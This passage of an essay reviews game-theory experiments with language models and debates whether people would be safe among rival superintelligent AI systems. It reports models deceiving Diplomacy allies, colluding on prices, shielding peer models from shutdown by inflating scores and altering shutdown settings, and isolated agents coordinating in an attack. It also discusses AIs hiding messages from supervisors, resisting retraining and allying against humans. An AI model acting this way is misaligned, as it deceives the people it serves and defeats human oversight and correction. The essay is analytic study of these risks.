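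The result for three players seems to support Waltz's view that a world with two powers is safer than one with several, though part of the increase is arithmetic, because any one player can start a war. If each player had an independent 41 per cent chance of attacking, war would break out in 65 per cent of games with two players and 79 per cent of games with three, without anyone becoming more aggressive. The arithmetic effect was probably somewhat smaller here, because some models attacked much more readily than others. The models' explanations also changed, and more of them mentioned being vulnerable and wanting to strike first. The game leaves out alliances, so it can't test whether two weaker players would unite against a stronger one.

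The models went to war less often when they could exchange messages, even though the messages were not binding. Nearly all the wars began in the first round, but players saw each other's messages only from the second. The mere prospect of talking therefore seems to have made the models less likely to attack. It may have made the prompt resemble games in which people usually cooperate, or the models may have predicted that talking would make peace last. If the first explanation is right, small changes to the prompt's wording could matter as much as the structure of the game. Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave as his models did.

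### Diplomacy and broken promises

The board game Diplomacy is a better test of alliances. Seven players each control a European great power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. The game has no dice, and nothing forces a player to keep a promise.

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that combined a language model with a separate program for planning moves in the board game Diplomacy. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Meta had tried to make it largely honest with its partners, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Deception* that it had planned some betrayals in advance. In one game, playing France, it agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea, then promised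 to help England if anyone moved there.

Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy, but newer language models do not. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiations. Larger models did best, though smaller ones played adequately. That June, Alex Duffy described in the online publication Every how OpenAI's o3 won by deceiving its allies. In one game, o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to leave an alliance by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then eliminated Claude.

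These games show that models can make alliances and lie convincingly without anyone training them to do so. They are weaker evidence that a model would lie elsewhere, because good human players also lie in Diplomacy, and other players usually accept it as part of the game. Only one player can win Diplomacy outright, so every alliance has to end before anyone can. States rarely face this constraint. Norway and Sweden, for example, can both prosper indefinitely.

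Models may also be worse at diplomacy than at planning. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and o1 in Diplomacy, first against passive opponents with no negotiation and then in games with two to five AI players. Across Diplomacy and the other strategy games it included, it found that models struggled especially when they had to coordinate with others under uncertainty. An AI system with this weakness might fail to form an alliance that would benefit everyone. Newer models have probably improved.

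### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Models differ in how they play simpler games too, and the differences seem fairly stable. Payne describes an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini exploited opponents that cooperated and punished those that did not. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did much worse as a result, while Claude was more flexible. Payne noticed similar tendencies in his nuclear games a year later, although the models were newer.

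Models that reason longer may see the benefits of cooperation, but they can also work out that they would gain more by cheating. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked models whether to keep 100 points or put them into a shared pool, which the researchers then doubled and divided equally. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 of them, so each does better by keeping the points, though all four double their points if everyone contributes. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20 per cent.

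The game involved a single decision, so keeping the points was the correct choice for a model that aimed only to maximise its own score. GPT-4o may have cooperated because people often say that sharing is good, not because it understood the game better. In a repeated game, the same ability to reason could lead a model to cooperate, because it would see that others might punish it later if it didn't.

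In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had models play a repeated public goods game in which they could choose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could pay to punish or reward each other. Some ordinary models reached and maintained a high level of cooperation, but reasoning models such as o1 struggled to do so, which suggests that longer reasoning did not reliably help even when punishment was available.

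Groups of models have similar trouble sharing resources. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a model fish in a lake that could hold 100 tonnes. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit. If each copy caught 10 tonnes, the lake would refill each month, but if each caught 15, only 25 tonnes would remain and the lake would be half full the next month. Most models exhausted their resources, and even the best one kept them going for a full year in less than 54 per cent of runs. Models did better when they could talk to each other and when they were asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

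These failures do not show that models need a government. Human fishing communities have managed shared waters for centuries with rules they enforced themselves, while researchers have given the models only a few simulated months to do the same. But in the sanctions experiment, the researchers designed the sanctions and the models only had to decide whether to join. Setting up a trusted judge, as Nozick imagined rival protection agencies would, is much harder because the models would have to agree on the judge's powers, pay for it and obey it when it ruled against them.

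### When models side with one another

In other experiments, models cooperate too well. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for competing companies. The models soon charged more than they would have under normal competition, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't message each other. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

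Prices like these come at customers' expense, and they can persist for the same reason that tit for tat works. A company that undercuts its rivals today can expect them to cut their prices tomorrow. The models' behaviour is therefore consistent with theories in which states cooperate when they expect to meet again.

Newer models also collude openly when they can talk. In February 2026 the company Andon Labs reported on a test in which AI models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, but sent them to expensive suppliers and kept the good ones secret. This looks a lot like an alliance between states, whose members work together against outsiders while each still tries to get ahead of the others.

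Rules against collusion seem to work better when they are enforced. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared simulated markets where models were only instructed not to collude with markets where a system detected and penalised collusion. The instruction made no reliable difference. The penalties reduced severe collusion from about half of the runs to about 6 per cent, but they relied on an enforcer, which rival states do not have.

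Some models have protected others from being shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary tasks that could lead to another model's shutdown. Models from several developers sometimes interfered without being asked, for example by giving the other model a better score than it deserved or by changing the settings that would have shut it down. They did this more often for models that had cooperated with them before, but sometimes also for models that had not.

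The models may have protected one another out of loyalty, but they may also have been imitating stories about AI or reluctant to destroy anything that seemed valuable. Testing whether they go to the same lengths to save an ordinary program would help distinguish these explanations. But their motives would matter little if the behaviour became common. For example, rival states could no longer trust AI systems to inspect each other's AI.

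Coordination also happens outside planned experiments. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked together in the attack on Hugging Face the month before. Cooperating copies of one developer's model are more like officials of one country than like several countries. A world with thousands of AI agents might therefore contain only a handful of powers, or just one if agents from different developers sided with each other as readily as copies do.

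### What carries over to more powerful systems

The models in these experiments learned from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers. In many of the games, the players were copies of a single model. They may therefore have understood each other better than rival systems with separate origins would. They may also have made the same mistakes, which makes a crisis more dangerous if, for example, both sides have learned that a leader must never back down.

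Current models also have few lasting goals of their own. A model that leads a country in one game can advise its enemy in the next. The researchers created the conflict through their instructions, so the experiments can't show whether future AI systems would want incompatible things. This gap seems serious because League and Dawson's players avoided war until one was ordered to win.

Nothing real was at stake either. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, but the countries the models ran had names like Red and Purple. In Payne's games, a nuclear strike could win outright, and a player that lost at the deadline had nothing left to protect. A player about to lose might therefore gamble on a nuclear attack even if it would never do so in reality. Conversely, a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

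How much this matters depends on whether the rivals are states or companies. For states, the crisis games are mainly useful for warning officials about the advice they might get from language models. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI, and cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects that found none for making nuclear decisions. The argument seems right for the near future, though advice can influence a leader who still makes the final decision. The market experiments probably apply best to companies, because companies already let software set prices and the experimental task is close to the real one.

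The evidence is weakest for AI systems acting for themselves. Such systems would keep what they won, remember who had betrayed them and have something to lose. Researchers could approximate these conditions by letting models keep their resources between games and repeatedly meet the same rivals under the same names. They could then test whether models form lasting alliances and whether models ever create an enforcer when the experiment doesn't provide one.

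## Whether people would be safe among rival AI systems

A balance of power protects the parties strong enough to be part of it. If several AI systems each became far more capable than people, they might deter one another for centuries while people had almost no influence on them. People's safety would then depend on the systems' goals and on whether the systems had any reason to leave people alone.

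### A gamble or a minority of allies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their preference for several superintelligent systems partly on a thought experiment. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being *aligned*, meaning that it shares human values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a ruler that cares about them. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth will be aligned. If the chances are independent, even ten systems have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one that is aligned, and 50 have a 99.5 per cent chance.

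If the aligned systems end up with a tenth of the world's resources, people get a guaranteed 10 per cent instead of a 10 per cent chance of everything. The average is the same, but the guarantee is attractive because the first tenth matters much more than the rest. A tenth of what superintelligent systems could produce would probably support everyone alive in great comfort, while a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing could mean a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

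But the chances are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the training methods all developers share do not work, and that if they do work, each system has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. Each system still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten is aligned falls from 65 to 20 per cent, and building more systems barely raises it. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that superintelligence will arrive as several distinct systems, with different architectures and jurisdictions, which should make their failures less alike. Even so, companies on different continents could make the same mistake if they rely on the same research.

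The argument also changes if alignment usually works. As a commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out, adding systems makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned, but also that at least one is badly aligned. If each system has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, a single ruler is probably safe, while ten independent systems have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one that is misaligned.

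### What a weak ally could do

Aligned systems with a tenth of the world's military power could not protect people by force if all the others attacked, but they might still be valuable as coalition partners, as small states sometimes are. Suppose two hostile systems each have 45 per cent of that power and the aligned systems have the other 10. Either hostile system could outmatch its rival with the aligned systems' help, so both have a reason to offer people something. A hostile system with 60 per cent would not need that help, so it would not have to offer people anything in return. The commenter similarly argues that people themselves might be unable to defeat either of two superintelligent systems but could still affect which one wins a conflict between them.

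A weak ally could also help by warning people. If ten systems planned to seize power, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned and revealing the plan, the plan would stay secret only 35 per cent of the time. But people would have to believe the warning, and a misaligned system could gain by making false accusations against its rivals.

People could also die in a war between AI systems that had nothing to do with them. AI systems do not eat or breathe, so they would have less reason than human governments to avoid poisoning farmland or the air. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars are likely enough, people might do better to gamble once on a single ruler. Suppose that gamble gives people a 10 per cent chance of survival, and that rivalry among many systems is harmless except for a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. People then have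 a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century of rivalry. Over 1,000 years, rivalry is the better choice only if the yearly risk is below about 0.23 per cent. To remain the better choice, a balance among AI systems would have to become safer over time, and the wars of human great powers give little reason to expect that.

### Alliances against people

Some people hope to control powerful AI systems by setting them against each other. For example, one system could inspect another's work and earn a reward for reporting misbehaviour. If the two have different goals, neither has an obvious reason to protect the other.

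Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that AI systems would ally against humans even if their goals conflicted with one another's. They might make deals by reading each other's code or building a joint successor, and these deals would leave people out. Systems under supervision might hide messages in ordinary text. Very good reasoners might even think similarly enough to predict each other's actions and coordinate without communicating.

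Ruthenis thinks all of this is plausible, but that the argument only requires AI systems to be able to negotiate with each other faster and more often than with people. For example, two industrial nations that hate each other might both want a tribe's land. The tribe's leader offers to help one of them lure the other into a trap. But the nations meet each other far more often than they meet the leader, and they understand each other much better. The first nation uses the leader's offer as a bargaining chip, the second makes a better offer, and they divide the land. Neither nation is loyal to the other, but the tribe still loses because it is absent from most of the negotiations.

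A commenter objected that real colonial powers fought each other constantly and that native peoples took sides. In what is now the United States, the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and the commenter thinks their choice of allies probably mattered. Ruthenis replied by asking how often colonised peoples ended up better off. Both have a point. Rivalry among colonial powers gave some peoples room to bargain, but it seldom let them keep their land permanently.

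The same commenter expects partly aligned systems to form a natural coalition, because they would all share some concern for people, while the other systems would have nothing in common except their opponents. This is encouraging if partial alignment is common, but if only a tenth of the systems care about people at all, the opposing coalition could be nine times as large.

Designers could make plotting harder by using software that handles one request and then forgets it, as another commenter describes. A system might check a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the safety of a building, with no memory of the patient and no information about who is watching. It would have little opportunity to negotiate with anyone. However, this design suits narrow services better than agents that work on a project for weeks and have to remember what they did. OpenAI's supposedly isolated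 agents also coordinated in 2026.

### Whether the law would cover people

AI systems that wanted to trade without constant fighting would need some form of property rights. If one system robbed people, the others would see that it broke rules when it could get away with it, and they might refuse to deal with that system. On this view, the systems' need to trust each other would keep people safe.

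Yudkowsky and Soares disagree in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, arguing that AI systems could agree on rules that protected only AI systems. A man who takes eggs from his hens does not make his neighbours worry about their own belongings. People who respected one another's property did not respect the dodo's, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property rights of people from other cultures, as the European empires did while keeping to one another's colonial boundaries. If AI systems could inspect each other's minds, they would not need to judge a partner's honesty by how it treated people.

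A system might still leave people's property alone to avoid setting a precedent. Suppose it could gain 5 by seizing the property and would lose 100 if stronger systems later did the same to it. If the seizure raises the chance of that by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 10, which is more than the gain, so the system should leave the property alone. If all the systems are confident that the rules will always protect AI, the chance may rise by only 2 points. The expected loss would then be only 2, and the system would come out ahead by seizing the property.

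This fear would probably be weakest among five systems of similar strength, because the line between them and people would be obvious. If there were thousands of systems, some only slightly more capable than a person and others vastly more so, the weaker ones would have reason to object to any rule that let the strong rob the weak. People might therefore be safer among many unequal systems than among a few great powers, provided the weaker systems could enforce their objections together.

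Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could keep legal control of a world in which AI systems had most of the ability. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Hardly anyone would expect this arrangement to last, though nobody could predict when the humans would revolt. People start with advantages that the mice lack, since they write the laws and run the power stations, but the comparison becomes more worrying as AI systems take over that work.

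### Giving AI systems rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. The aim of these rights is to protect people, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

AI systems are currently the property of the companies that make them. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. A capable system would foresee this and have a reason to resist, and governments would help the owner. Threatening the system with punishment would add little, because it already expects its owner to delete or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

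| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner of the war could abolish the court that would enforce it. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off would not be enough either. The right would benefit the AI and burden people, so the AI would expect people to withdraw it once the burden became significant.

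*Against Coercion* relies more on security. It proposes giving each AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and of the computing power it needs to exist, and argues that no AI would then need to seek dominance over the others. That might satisfy a system that only wanted to survive, but one whose goals required more chips would still have something to gain from conquest.

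Ordinary trade is small enough for a court to handle. Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. If both sides keep the deal, each gets 3. If no court will enforce it, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each then expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade, and each gets 1. If a court makes a cheater pay damages, the cheater gets only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the deal.

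A successful attack brings a one-time gain of 5,000. A trade brings each side only 3, but trading can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001.

That total assumes that trade continues for long enough. Salib and Goldstein say that if the parties cared less about later gains, they would generally just need more exchanges. But if they discount the future steeply enough, no number of exchanges is sufficient. For example, if each exchange has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, the expected total from trade is 3,000, and attacking is better. For trade to be better, the chance would have to be below 0.06 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but an AI that expected to become much stronger than people soon might well expect trade to end.

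Even if trade is worth more than conquest, peace is not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by waiting. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 20,000, a chance of about 6 per cent is enough. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result in a game between people and one AI. In that game, peace can be stable if the AI expects to gain more from cooperation than from confrontation, but otherwise people do best to strike first.

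At first, human courts would enforce the contracts, backed by the police. They could not do so against an AI stronger than the state, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. Having several AI systems might help. If one attacked the courts, the others would have a reason to defend them, because they could lose their own property and contracts. But the AI systems could also set up new courts that were closed to people, which would fit what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. We cannot use Salib and Goldstein's model to judge which is more likely, because it treats all AI systems as a single player. They defend this assumption by arguing that identical copies with the same goals would act as one, and that the first such AI might draw investment away from others.

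The proposal would also give AI systems something to lose, so fines could deter them. To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny them the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves and keep their affairs private. Self-improvement could shift the balance of power suddenly, and secrecy would make it harder for people to judge the systems' strength. Such shifts and uncertainty are the two main reasons rational rivals fight, so the restrictions make sense. But an AI that wanted to grow might see the restrictions as a reason to rebel.

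*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that today's AI development does not meet the conditions for stable cooperation, partly because an AI has no remedy against people who break their side of a bargain. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a secure legal status could encourage advanced systems to cooperate. It adds that people could take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so the AI's rights might not conflict with safety measures.

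### What people would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. In a 1999 review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. But in these cases, each side had something the other wanted. If people had nothing to offer AI systems, the systems would again do better to take what they wanted.

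People could sell resources they already own, but only until the AI systems had bought everything they wanted. After that, people would have something to trade only if their work was valuable. It could be valuable even if AI systems were better at every job, because of what economists call *comparative advantage*. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Doing it herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost earnings, so she hires the accountant.

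Salib and Goldstein apply the idea to an AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers better than any person, but controlling a repair robot would use chip time it could otherwise spend on finding primes. It might do better to hire people for the maintenance and give them in return something it could produce with little chip time, such as a vaccine formula.

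Trade with an AI would protect people only if they did not use up whatever the AI is short of. Suppose the AI could make a repair with an hour of chip time and 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, while a human technician would need no chip time but 5 kilowatt-hours for food, heating and transport. An AI short of chips would hire the technician. An AI short of energy would do the repair itself and would also have a reason to take the energy that people use to stay alive.

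Even when trade is worthwhile, the pay may be too low to live on. If a machine could prepare the lawyer's tax return for $2, the accountant could keep the job only by charging less. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but their work was often worth less than their feed. People who owned land or shares might not need wages, but they would then depend on AI systems to respect their property, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems would do so.

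Trade seems most likely to protect people while AI systems are strong enough to be dangerous but still need human help. Salib and Goldstein aim their proposal mainly at this period, and they think comparative advantage could make it last much longer than most people expect. A system that could reliably overpower humanity and needed nothing from it would have little reason to bargain with people.

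### One authority or many

People who would rather have one accountable authority worry about how much damage any one group or AI system could do in a world with many powerful AI systems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that many groups might gain the means to launch biological or cyber attacks that threaten civilisation, and that some AI system might always be attempting a takeover. A single authority could watch for both the attacks and the takeover attempts.

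The essay replies that such an authority could impose its values permanently and would attract ruthless people who wanted to run it. It would also have fewer outsiders looking for flaws in its AI, so a deceptive system might be more likely to fool it. The prospect of it could provoke rival powers to attack before it was complete.

Millidge adds that people could learn from their mistakes if there were many systems. He thinks the researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 if they had had only one attempt and had never seen a similar model, whereas developers later managed reasonably well by trial and error. If a single system ruled, people might have no chance to correct their first serious mistake. But he warns that competition could gradually push even aligned systems away from human values, and that safeguards against a takeover would also stop an aligned system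 from removing its misaligned rivals.

Both sides can agree that tyranny and catastrophic attacks are terrible. The factual belief that most divides them is whether the other systems could contain a bad one before it did irreversible harm. Suppose each system has an independent 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and that nobody could contain a single ruler that was not. People would then have a 90 per cent chance of being safe under one ruler. With ten systems, their chances would depend on containment:

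| Chance of containing each misaligned system | Chance that people are safe with ten systems |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Millidge compares containment to how a society lives with criminals without letting them run it. This hope is reasonable if defence is about as easy as attack and most systems are aligned. It is much less reasonable if one system could release a deadly virus before anyone noticed, or if only a tenth of the systems are aligned. With so few aligned systems, misaligned ones would do most of the containing. They would have good reason to stop a rival from taking over the world, but not to stop it from harming people.
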